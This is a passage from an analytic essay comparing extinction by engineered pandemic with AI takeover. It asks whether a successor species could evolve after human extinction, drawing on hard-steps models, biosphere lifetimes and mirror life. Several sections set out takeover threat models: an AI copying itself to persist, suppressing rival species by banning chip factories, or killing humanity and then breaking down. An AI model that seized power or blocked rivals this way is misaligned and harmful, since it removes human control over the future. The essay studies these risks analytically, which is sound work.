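### When probability matters more than the successor

We can compare the two dangers overall by multiplying each loss by its probability. On Ord's figures, the chance of avoiding a takeover is about 0.9. If the AI's future is worthless and no successor is possible, the expected loss is 0.03 from engineered pandemics and 0.10 from AI, so AI is about three times as important. With r at 0.8 and k at 0.75, the expected loss from pandemics drops to 0.012, and AI becomes about eight times as important. This treats all of Ord's pandemic risk as extinction risk, which exaggerates the effect. Someone who trusted Ord's numbers would rank AI first in both cases.

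Someone might accept the biorisk experts' 1% for pandemics but put the chance of a takeover at only 0.1%. Even allowing for a successor species, their expected loss from pandemics would be 0.004, four times their expected loss from AI, because the tenfold gap in probability outweighs the effect of a successor.

For people who think a takeover is unlikely, the chance of a successor species changes which risk ranks first only if a pandemic that kills everyone is between 1 and 2.5 times as likely as a takeover. If the pandemic had a 2% chance and the takeover 1%, counting a possible successor would move AI ahead of pandemics. The range from 1 to 2.5 is narrow compared with the disagreement about the probabilities. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure, partly because Ord includes permanent collapse.

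If Christiano is right, timing widens the gap further. The formula applies only to pandemics that arrive before the AI transition, so if that transition comes within three years, most of the pandemic risk expected by 2100 falls too late to count. The biorisk experts' 1%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, comes to about 0.04% for three years. If AI made those years five times as dangerous, in line with the forecasters' rise from 0.3% to 1.5% for smaller epidemics, the risk would still be only about 0.2%, against Christiano's 15% for loss of control. A sceptic who thought Christiano's number was a hundred times too high would be comparing 0.2% with 0.15%, and the chance of a successor would then decide which danger ranked higher.

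## How likely is another intelligent species after a pandemic that killed everyone?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ape that lived five or six million years ago. Some of that ape's descendants developed science in that time, so others might too, and Earth will probably stay habitable for about a hundred times as long.

In a reply to Harling, Carl Shulman argued that if a disease killed every human but not most other species, chimpanzees would be well placed to follow the path humans took. If the primates died too, more distant relatives would be well placed to do so. He was therefore fairly confident that intelligent life would return. He was less hopeful about an asteroid impact, because our technology and food stores would make us so hard to wipe out that any impact severe enough to do it would also have killed a great many other species.

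The chance of re-evolution, r, depends on how long Earth will stay habitable, how likely it was that apes would evolve into a species capable of engineering, and which animals would survive the disease. The survivors would differ a lot from one disease to another.

### How much time is left

The sun is slowly getting brighter, and plants and animals will die out long before it swallows Earth in about five billion years. As the brighter sun warms the climate, rain will dissolve rock faster, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. On the traditional view, the air will eventually hold too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow, and the animals that depend on them will starve.

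Estimates of how long plants will survive have risen considerably. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that plants had about 100 million years left. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to 900 million, because some plants, including maize and many grasses, can live on much less carbon dioxide than most. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised it again, to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. Recent data suggest that heat speeds up the dissolving of rock less than earlier researchers assumed. If so, carbon dioxide falls slowly enough that heat kills the plants before they run short of it. With less favourable assumptions, the same model gives them only about half a billion years.

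Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) give the newest estimate of how long plants can survive in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*. They used a three-dimensional climate model, while most earlier work used much simpler ones. They found that plants would starve in about 1.35 billion years if they need as much carbon dioxide as researchers usually assume, and that the hardiest could last about 1.8 billion years.

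These dates are for plants. Large animals would struggle to survive much earlier, and apes could not build cities on a planet where only the toughest grasses grow. Graham and colleagues use an average temperature of 65°C as the heat limit, based on a grass that lives in volcanically heated soil with the help of a fungus that must itself carry a particular virus.

Animals also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated the past 600 million years about 400,000 times with different assumptions, kept the 4,787 runs that ended with something like today's atmosphere and climate, and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. The fall was abrupt, so oxygen dropped below 10% only about 30 million years earlier.

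Ozaki and Reinhard's estimate of a billion years is for air with far less oxygen than a species that smelts metal needs. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), an open fire needs air with at least 88% of today's oxygen, and people could not live for long with much less than 55%. A new industrial civilisation would therefore have less than a billion years to emerge, unless plants last as long as Graham and colleagues think and keep the oxygen up. Ord told Big Think that Earth probably has only about 500 million years left for complex life. A range from half a billion to a billion years seems reasonable, and even the lower figure is several times longer than mammals have had since the dinosaurs died.

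### A failure chance of 1 in 10^79

Rethink Priorities, a research group, has been developing a software tool that compares how much good money does in different causes. In an online discussion of the tool, one commenter turned the chimpanzee argument into a number. The commenter assumed that the wait for a new species follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of success in the next million years is always the same, however long the wait has already lasted. Then:

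*chance of no successor = e^(−T/m)*

Here T is the time available and m is the average wait. The commenter took T as a billion years and m as 5.5 million years, the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This makes T about 182 times m, and the chance of failure about 1 in 10^79.

The commenter did not take this figure literally and said the true chance of failure was higher because the model might be wrong. For a repeat of the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, they put the chance of no full recovery at about 0.05%, which corresponds to an average wait of about 130 million years.

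The formula is reasonable, but the value of m is not, because the commenter measured the wait only on the one lineage that we know succeeded. The chimpanzee lineage split from the same ancestor and has had the same 5.5 million years without building a civilization. The gorilla and orangutan lineages have had even longer. If we count these failures, the average wait must be longer than 5.5 million years, but we can't estimate how much longer from a single success.

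The table applies the formula to a range of average waits.

| Average wait (m) | r if 500 million years remain | r if 1 billion years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 million years | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 million years | 99% | almost 100% |
| 500 million years | 63% | 86% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 63% |
| 5 billion years | 10% | 18% |
| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% |

The disagreement about how long Earth has left hardly matters if the average wait, m, is 100 million years or less. If m is very long, doubling the time left roughly doubles r, but r stays small. r therefore depends mostly on m, and estimates of m could reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand.

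A second commenter in the same discussion gave a 20% chance that intelligent life would not re-evolve on Earth, because of some unknown obstacle that we happened to get past. That would make r 0.8, as in the first worked example above. The commenter later became more optimistic because the gap between the first primates and civilisation looked quite short. This sounds like the lottery winner's mistake again, but there is a better argument behind it, which depends on how luck and timing are connected.

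### Why a lucky species would find itself late

The physicist Brandon Carter worked out this connection. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), he illustrated the underlying problem with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. The farmer sets a mousetrap, which is too small to catch a rat, and catches a mouse. This is no evidence that mice are taking the wheat, because the trap would have caught a mouse whichever animal was responsible.

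We cannot conclude that intelligence evolves easily just because it evolved here. Intelligent life might evolve on most planets like Earth or on one in a trillion, but in either case everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did evolve. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Carter thought the timing of our evolution could still be evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the sun will shine for about ten billion. There is no obvious reason for those numbers to be so close, since biology has little to do with the physics of stars. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should have expected to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than any star lasts, it almost never happens. In the rare cases where it does, it will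 probably take up a good part of the time available, just as the few students who finish an exam that is far too long will mostly finish near the end.

Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one step, and probably no more than two, that was very unlikely to happen in the time available. Researchers now call these hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy for someone with hundreds of throws but a hard step for someone with only a dozen.

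In Carter's model the number of hard steps is related to how close to the end we arrived. If there were n of them, the time left afterwards should on average be the planet's whole habitable life divided by n + 1, so:

*n ≈ time already taken ÷ time remaining*

Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years. If it has a billion left, the formula suggests four or five hard steps. Graham and colleagues get two or three with their longest estimate, 1.86 billion years. A longer future therefore makes a successor more likely for two reasons. It gives evolution more time, and it implies fewer hard steps, which makes it less likely that one of them happened after our ancestors were already apes. Graham and colleagues caution that even a single hard step could be so improbable that intelligent life would still be extremely rare.

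Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reworked the argument using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a spread of possible answers and adjusts it to fit the evidence. They assumed almost nothing about how long an evolutionary transition typically takes, allowing anything from the time a bacterium needs to divide to ten billion billion years. In a model with two transitions, the origin of life and the emergence of human intelligence, they initially put 58% of the probability on rates that would give a planet like Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Adding the evidence raised that share to about 97%.

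The result depends heavily on that starting range. The fossil record fits a typical wait of a trillion years as well as one of a billion billion years, so the evidence alone cannot rule out the extremes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how narrow the range would have to be to reverse their conclusion. In a model with three transitions, they would have to assume that no transition typically takes longer than 40 billion years to give even 10% of the probability to rates at which intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of appearing. They think this assumption is too confident, given how little anyone knows about the processes involved.

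These figures cover all of evolution from a lifeless planet to an intelligent species, so none of them can be used as a value for r. A virus that killed only humans would undo very little of that evolution. Earth would still have complex cells, sexual reproduction, large brains and hands. A successor is unlikely only if one of the hard steps came late, in the evolution of humans from animals like those that would survive.

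### Did our luck come after the apes?

Carter suspected that the evolution of human intelligence included a hard step. According to Mills and colleagues, his two original candidates for hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", which presumably happened after our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees'. Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes the origin of humans. MacAskill gave a similar reason in *What We Owe the Future* for doubting that another species would replace us: the unlikely step may be the one from other animals to humans.

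The biologist Ernst Mayr also thought our kind of intelligence was unlikely to evolve, because only one of the 50 billion or so species that have lived on Earth developed it. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that there might be many routes to intelligence, and that the combined chance could be high even if each route was very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who recount this exchange, suggest language as a possible bottleneck. Human language lets us build phrases inside other phrases without limit. If that ability needed a particular combination of mutations, none of them useful alone, it might almost never arise. Other researchers think language developed gradually, much as eyes did, because each improvement was useful.

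Eyes have evolved about 40 times, and many parts of human intelligence have also evolved more than once. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems, although our last common ancestor with them was probably a tiny sea worm. According to Big Think, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris concludes that evolution tends to arrive at the same solutions, and that a self-aware, intelligent species was a likely result. Shulman draws a more careful conclusion from the same animals in a set of slides. Shulman suggests that getting from a worm to a crow or an octopus is fairly easy, but that getting from a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human might still be a hard step. Another possibility Shulman raises is that we were lucky that the worm's nervous system happened to be easy to extend. In that case all the worm's descendants inherited the same advantage,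 and a successor species could build on it.

Mills and colleagues go further and question whether there were any hard steps. An event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first species to succeed may have prevented others from following, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder". Humans might have done this by taking over the way of life that other clever primates would have needed. Researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

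If humans have been preventing other species from evolving human-like intelligence, a pandemic that killed everyone would remove that obstacle. However, the importance of this effect is easy to overstate.

For most of the past five million years, no species was advanced enough to stop others from evolving human-level intelligence, but the chimpanzees' ancestors still did not evolve it. Neanderthals are only weak evidence that it would evolve again, because they shared nearly all of our evolutionary path and so hardly count as a separate case.

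Mills and colleagues also suggest that humans may have evolved so late because Earth's air lacked enough oxygen for us until then. It has reliably held enough for only about 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Carter, by contrast, assumed that nothing in particular had delayed us. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried adding an oxygen delay to their own model. This raised the estimated probability of faster evolution, but still left over 60% of the probability on rates that would give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

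The second commenter's short gap is more helpful here because it bears directly on the last stretch, from our shared ancestor with chimpanzees to civilisation. Suppose this step was so hard that it would normally take far longer than Earth has. In the rare cases where it happened anyway, it would be about equally likely to happen at any point in the next billion years, so the chance of its happening within the first 5.5 million years would be only about 0.5%. If the step was easy, with an average wait of 5.5 million years, that chance would be 63%. The short gap therefore favours an easy step by more than a hundred to one, even after allowing for the fact that only successful species can ask the question.

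This argument is weakest in its choice of starting date. We count from the split from chimpanzees because they are our closest living relatives, but we should count from when animals first became capable of taking the step. If monkeys were already clever enough 50 million years ago, the 0.5% becomes about 5%. If suitable animals have existed for 300 million years, it becomes 23%, and the timing is only weak evidence. Apes also may not last for a billion years. If each line of clever apes survives for only a few million years, any success has to come quickly, however unlikely success is.

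Even so, the timing and the abilities we share with crows and octopuses give some reason to think that any unlikely steps toward human intelligence mostly happened before apes evolved. For a virus that spared chimpanzees, an r above one half seems more reasonable to me than one below it.

Both 0.6 and the second commenter's original estimate of 0.8 fall within that range. Near-certainty is harder to defend, because nobody has seen a second species evolve human-like intelligence.

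The figure could be much higher under the self-indication assumption, a disputed philosophical rule that favours theories on which more observers exist. Suppose it initially seemed equally likely that the universe contains ten civilisations or ten billion. Under this rule, our existence makes the larger number a billion times more likely than the smaller. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that applying the rule reverses their result and makes fast, reliable evolution the favoured hypothesis. They do not adopt it, partly because it would also support almost any bizarre theory that included enough observers.

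### Does the arrival of AI tell us anything?

One of Harling's readers suggested that if intelligence evolves easily, it may also be easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had already examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and pointed out that it is subject to the same selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet. They concluded that the evidence from evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that AI is feasible, because it rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

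Shulman and Bostrom also noted that the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary for anyone confident enough that AI programmers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. Today's AI systems make the argument nearly unnecessary for everyone else too.

The reverse inference, that intelligence must evolve easily because engineers succeeded in building AI, is also weak. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that re-running the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Engineers instead trained their systems largely on human writing. Their success shows that a machine can learn a great deal from a civilisation's records, but chimpanzees would not have that help.

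### Which animals would survive?

All of this assumes that the apes outlive us, but they catch many of our diseases. Common human respiratory viruses have killed wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast and Uganda. Ebola killed thousands of gorillas in the Republic of Congo in the early 2000s. Gorillas at the San Diego Zoo Safari Park caught COVID-19 in 2021, probably from a keeper, though they recovered. Bostrom expects that the great apes would die out in many of the ways humanity could end. These cases make that plausible for some pandemics, as it is for asteroids.

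Wild apes live in scattered groups that seldom meet, and once the last people had died, nobody would bring the infection into the forest. Hunting and deforestation, which now threaten apes much more than human colds do, would also stop. A virus that killed every human might well leave enough chimpanzees for their numbers to recover.

If the apes died too, the next candidates would be monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 30 million years ago. Starting from a monkey might add a few tens of millions of years, a small part of the time available. Losing the apes would matter much more if they had already passed a hard step that monkeys had not. If every primate died, the successor might have to come from raccoons, crows or something like Christiano's lizards, and more steps along the way might require luck.

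Shulman's remark about asteroids applies to diseases too. A disease would have to be very unusual to kill every human, and isolated survivors would find it harder to escape one that also infected other animals. We should therefore expect pandemics that cause human extinction to harm other species more often than ordinary pandemics do. A value of r based on a virus that infects only humans is probably too high for the average case.

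### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a biological danger that might prevent a successor species from evolving. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people and in many animals and plants, and might spread widely through the natural world. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create them. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror cells. In 2025, scientists and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks and where to limit related research.

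Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so predictions about which species it would kill rest on what biologists know about immune systems. Some species might resist it, and survivors would have hundreds of millions of years to adapt and spread. But an outbreak that killed most large land animals and many of the plants they eat would remove the apes, the monkeys and probably the crows. Octopuses might survive in the sea, but no animal can light a fire there. Tonn's question about whether intelligence could evolve again from very simple life seemed too pessimistic for a human virus, but it would fit this case much better.

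In the first worked example, where r was 0.8, an AI takeover was 3.1 times as bad as a pandemic that killed everyone. If mirror life reduced r to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the loss from the pandemic would rise from 0.32 to 0.74. The takeover would then be only about 1.35 times as bad, close to the 1.25 that the formula gives when no successor is possible.

Most people who worry about extinction by engineered disease worry about more than one kind. Suppose half of the risk came from viruses that spare other animals, with r at 0.8, and half from mirror life, with r at 0.1. The average loss would then be 0.53, and a takeover would be about 1.9 times as bad. Someone who accepted the argument about successors would have reason to worry less about the viruses, but almost none to worry less about mirror life.

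## Is AI takeover the only catastrophe that closes off every successor?

Mirror life could prevent a successor species by killing the animals that might have evolved into one, while an AI that had taken over could prevent one without harming those animals. Suppose the AI left the Congo rainforest alone, and twenty million years later the descendants of chimpanzees began to smelt copper there. The AI would have had all that time to anticipate them, would still control everything outside the forest, and could stop them whenever it chose.

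*Not all x-risk is the same* puts the chance that an AI catastrophe would also prevent a successor species "pretty close to 1", but gives no argument for the figure. It would be too high if an AI might well destroy humanity and then break down. Even if the figure is right, AI is a special case only if other catastrophes usually allow a successor.

### How a ruling AI would block a new species

A takeover rules out a successor species only if AI stays in power for as long as evolution might need to produce one, which could be hundreds of millions of years. AI would not die of old age, because a program can copy itself exactly and move to new machines as the old ones wear out. It could also keep copies around other stars, out of reach of any disaster on Earth. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that humanity, once it lost control, would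 probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

Over such a long time the AI's goals might change, or a rival AI might overthrow it, but neither would help the chimpanzees if some AI was still in charge afterwards. Earth would be open to a successor again only if every AI on it stopped working or the one in charge gave up power. An AI with a limited goal might finish its task and switch itself off, but if its goal required the result to last, it would have a reason to stay and guard that result.

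The AI would also compete with other life for land and energy. Its solar panels would take sunlight from plants, and large enough industry could heat the planet until the oceans boiled. An AI that wanted raw materials might even take the Earth apart, since nearly all of the planet's matter lies out of reach below the surface.

An AI could spare the Earth and lose little of what it stood to gain elsewhere. Redwood Research estimates that moving more of the AI's industry into space would delay its expansion by less than three years, and probably less than one. It would lose perhaps a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So the forests might survive, but a billionth of those resources could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared only about the total would not give that up to save them.

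If the forests did survive, the AI would still have a reason to keep new species from becoming powerful. A species that could make computer chips could build another AI, which might be the only thing on Earth able to threaten the first one. The ruling AI could prevent this without killing anyone, by letting the chimpanzees' descendants have farms, cities and universities but forbidding chip factories. They might live well, but they would not be humanity's successor, because the AI would still decide what happened to the rest of the universe. A generous AI might hand over control, but that would be surprising from an AI that had taken power from the humans who made it.

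### An AI that destroys humanity and then breaks down

If an AI killed everyone and then failed to keep itself running, that would not strictly be a takeover, because its control would not last. Earth would be much as it would be after a pandemic that killed everyone, with no working machines and perhaps some chimpanzees. But people who work on AI safety are trying to prevent this outcome too, so it matters when comparing their work with biosecurity.

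One model of longtermist priorities assumes only a 50% chance that an AI with goals its makers did not intend would go on to settle space. The main argument for this low figure is that an AI could destroy humanity more easily than it could survive without us. Designing a deadly virus is mostly intellectual work, while keeping power stations running takes a lot of manual work. AI will probably master the intellectual work first, so for a time it might be able to kill everyone while still needing people to keep it running.

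This gap clearly exists in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if everyone dropped dead, AI systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips from it. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the chips AI runs on last only about five to seven years, and that making new ones depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

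Cotra points out in a later essay that no major industry has ever been able to produce anything without people, since even machines like combine harvesters need them. She would not be very surprised if AI systems could already make some slow progress on AI research by themselves. She expects chip and electricity production to take longer, because they require robots as well as intelligence.

The robots are improving quickly but are still far from ready. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human hands, but that building a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, manufacturers in China expect to ship 62,500 humanoid robots in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. At one car-parts factory, these robots take 35 to 40 seconds to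 load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would run only until the electricity failed.

How long the gap will last is much less clear. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* contains two very different forecasts. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to keep itself going without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

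Lee is doubtful partly because the delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier are still not common. He also thinks much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads, so if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines, even with their textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those skills because it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might not need humanoid robots, because it might invent tiny machines that copy themselves like bacteria.

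Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) is closer to Lee's view and predicts that the remaining problems will take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. A robotics founder cited in the Hindustan Times article expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like it. Even if he is right, a robot that can assemble others from parts would still be far from able to mine the metal and make the chips.

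An AI would have little reason to kill everyone during this gap. AI Impacts argues that doing so would be suicide, and that an AI with long-term goals would need to survive to pursue them. It might believe it could run the supply chain alone, but it would have to test this first, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one hiding its intentions. It would be safer to wait, or to keep the necessary workers alive. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people.

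An AI that tried to kill everyone might also break down before it finished. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he led of how AI could cause human extinction. His team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but isolated communities would hide from it, and the AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed to reach them. If the AI failed at that point, the survivors would repopulate the Earth, and no successor species would have to evolve.

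Some of the methods Vermeer considers would be almost as bad for chimpanzees as for people. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, much stronger than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for humans, and most other large animals would probably die as well. If an AI did this and then broke down, it would no longer rule Earth, but the best candidates to replace us would be gone.

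### War between AIs, and AIs that do not care about surviving

AI systems might also destroy one another. Current systems give better answers when they have longer to think, but a battle between AIs might last only milliseconds. Even very intelligent systems might therefore make bad decisions and wreck the power stations and factories they all need. They could plan in advance, but each would try to make the others' plans useless.

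AIs could plausibly blunder this way, but it would leave Earth to the animals only if no AI survived. Even if AIs can make a decision in a millisecond, destroying every factory and power station on several continents takes much longer. One surviving group of AIs that could repair itself would be enough to block a new species. At present no AI could repair itself without people, so a war that killed everyone now would end the AIs too. If Cotra is right, that may no longer be true by the late 2030s.

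Developers might also train AI systems not to value their own survival, or to care little about the distant future. Such an AI might destroy humanity and then let itself fall apart. But if the training worked, the AI would have less reason to seize power, so we should expect the training to have failed in most AIs that take over. An exception would be an AI that released a virus because a suicidal group told it to, though this is closer to an engineered pandemic than to a takeover.

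The assumed 50% chance therefore seems too low for an AI capable of a real takeover, though it might be reasonable for a catastrophe caused by a weaker AI in the next few years. The other 50% also includes cases where an AI never settles space but remains an obstacle to chimpanzees becoming our successors on Earth.

This does not change the comparison with pandemics much. In the first worked example, the loss was 1 from a takeover and 0.32 from a pandemic that killed everyone. If an AI killed everyone and then broke down, a successor's future would on average be worth 0.48, so the loss would be 0.52. If one in ten AI catastrophes went this way, the average loss from an AI catastrophe would be about 0.95, still almost three times the loss from the pandemic. If half did, the average loss would be 0.76, or about 2.4 times the loss from the pandemic.

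### Would people survive a takeover?

Redwood Research estimates that everyone would die in about a quarter of AI takeovers. Around 15 percentage points of that come from the AI's industry making the Earth uninhabitable. About 5 come from the AI killing people to make the takeover easier, and about 4 from an AI that actively wanted people dead or wanted to alter them so much that it amounted to death.

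The estimate is not higher mainly because an AI would need so few of its resources to keep people alive. It could build shelters and move everyone into them, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. It might do so out of slight kindness, or because aliens it expected to meet might give it something in return. A critic objected that something you care about slightly can lose out every time. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches. Redwood Research replied that by slight kindness it meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, as most people would give up one more galaxy rather than kill a planet of aliens to get it.

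MacAskill's more optimistic estimate of human survival, perhaps 80% or more, also rests on how few resources we would need. In his reply to Hutchinson, he calculated that our civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and a small human population would need much less. Only a few of the AIs would have to care about keeping us alive. They might be nostalgic, want to study us, or have promised some people safety in return for help.

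Another participant in that discussion, Linch, thought the death toll would be either below 5% or above 95%, even in a very violent takeover, and found a figure like 35% implausible. Redwood Research had used 35% as its average for takeovers that some people survive. The two views could be compatible, because an average of 35% could result if most of these takeovers killed almost nobody and the rest killed almost everyone.

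These estimates have little evidence behind them because they depend on the motives of machines that do not exist yet. MacAskill gives good reasons to think that an AI could easily spare the resources to keep us alive. It is harder to say whether it would want to, and an AI with some interest in people might prefer altered people or digital copies to existing people.

However, human survival matters less to the comparison with pandemics than one might expect. If the AI gave humanity a star of its own, which Redwood Research thinks would take almost none of the AI's resources, more people might live happily there than have ever lived on Earth. But the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and the AI would decide what happened around all the others. A longtermist who values the future by the number of good lives in it would still count nearly all of it as lost, unless the AI did something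 worthwhile with its share. The survivors could not take control of the other stars later unless the AI broke down or gave up power.

### Dictators

Human rulers might also prevent a successor species. One of Harling's readers pointed out that humanity could trap itself in a permanent dystopia, and Harling agreed that a lasting totalitarian regime would probably prevent other intelligent life from evolving. The regime would occupy the land, and it would have as much reason as an AI to suppress rivals.

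The reader added that such a dystopia need not be brutal. People might decide to let nature run its course and stay on Earth forever as its caretakers. They would waste most of what humanity could have achieved, but evolution could continue around them. If they were sincere, they might even let a new intelligent species leave Earth and settle space.

A regime rules out successors only if it lasts, because if it fell, even after a thousand years, humans would still be here to try again. So far, no regime has lasted. Hutchinson notes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died naturally. AI could remove this limit, perhaps by running a copy of the dictator's mind on a computer. But she also notes that advanced AI would bring new technology very quickly, which could bring a regime down.

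A permanent dictatorship would probably need obedient AI systems to enforce it. It would then differ from an AI takeover only in who gave the orders. If a future under a dictator were worth 0.3 of a good human one, the loss would be 0.7, more than twice the loss from the pandemic in the first worked example. A developer who made AI perfectly obedient would prevent a takeover but not a dictatorship of this kind.

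*Not all x-risk is the same* lists other events that might end all life on Earth, including gamma-ray bursts, very large asteroids and "grey goo" (tiny machines that copy themselves out of control). It estimates that such an event would be about three times as bad as one that killed only humans. Bursts and asteroids that severe are so rare that they hardly affect the ranking, and nobody knows how to make grey goo.

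### A pandemic that leaves AI running

A pandemic could also leave AI in control of Earth, even if no AI had planned it. Cotra imagines a plague that kills everyone in early 2036, and thinks AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries afterwards. If she is right, a pandemic in the late 2030s could leave chimpanzees with no more chance of producing a successor species than a takeover would. By Lee's median estimate, though, the machines would shut down after any such pandemic that struck before about the 2070s, leaving the planet to the animals.

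An AI that outlived us in this way would not have seized power, so its goals might be the ones its makers intended. It might try to do what people would have wanted, perhaps by raising new humans from frozen embryos. In that case the pandemic would be a terrible interruption but might do little damage to the long-run future. Or the AI might only keep its own machines running, and block every later species by occupying the planet.

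Suppose half of the pandemics that killed everyone left behind this kind of purposeless AI, whose future was worth nothing. In the first worked example, the loss from those pandemics would be 0.8 rather than 0.32, and the average loss would be 0.56. A takeover would then be only 1.8 times as bad as a pandemic. If the surviving AI brought humanity back instead, the gap would be wider than in the original example.

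*What novel, actionable advice does longtermism offer?* (Bouchard, 2024) asked what longtermism could tell people who already worried about existential risk. When the discussion turned to whether intelligent life would evolve again, one commenter guessed that 90% or more of the ways humanity could go extinct involve AI agents or some other condition that would severely limit new intelligent life. The commenter therefore thought it hardly mattered how good the next species would be, but called the guess "low-resilience", meaning that a little new evidence could change it.

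AI can account for 90% of the risk of human extinction only if extinction from other causes is very unlikely. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, AI has a 2.5% chance of causing extinction. All other causes together would then have to come to less than about 0.3%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for engineered pathogens is well below that limit, but the biorisk experts' estimate of 1% is above it.

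Even if the commenter is right, most of the 90% may be AI takeovers, which nobody expected to leave room for a successor. The argument about pandemics concerns the other 10%, where people are gone, no AI is running and animals are still alive. In those cases, the value of the next species' future could still make up for much or very little of the loss.

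## Would a successor use the future as well as humans would?

Suppose a virus killed everyone and, 200 million years later, the descendants of lizards launched rockets. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christiano thought such creatures would want very different things from us and might build a very different world. He would prefer humans to settle space, but he would rather let the lizards take over than run a significant risk of extinction.

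Christiano did not say how large a risk he meant. In a 2018 essay about AI, he used 10% for a similar choice. If he had the same figure in mind here, he would value the lizards' future at 90% or more of ours, since someone who accepts a 10% chance of losing everything keeps 90% of the value on average.

Wiblin was not sure that humans would use the future better than a successor, because we are one of many civilisations that might have evolved, and a civilisation of lizards could have done better or worse. That would be a good argument for someone who knew nothing about either species. But we know what we care about, and other humans are more likely than another species to care about it too.

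In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz prefer humans because they think our descendants would probably agree more often than another species with what we would want if we knew more and had much longer to think. They assume that what we would want then depends partly on human culture and the human brain. Several people who read a draft disagreed, because they expected their considered values not to depend on anything peculiar to humans. A commenter on *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”* thought that if other species count morally, it is not obvious that the presence or absence of humans affects the long-term future nearly as much.

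The reader who questioned Harling about this imagined two people. Alice thinks a new species' actions would be 100% as valuable as humans' actions, and Bob thinks 10%. In the first worked example, with a 0.8 chance of re-evolution, Alice would put the loss from a pandemic that killed everyone at 0.16 and Bob would put it at 0.74. The reader added that someone could also expect the new species to do nothing of value, or things we should oppose.

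### Does k cancel out?

Harling replies that k should not affect how we compare risks. This holds for two catastrophes that leave the same chance of a successor, such as two viruses that kill only humans. Both would have the same r and k in the loss formula, V(1 − rk), so they would be equally bad whatever k was.

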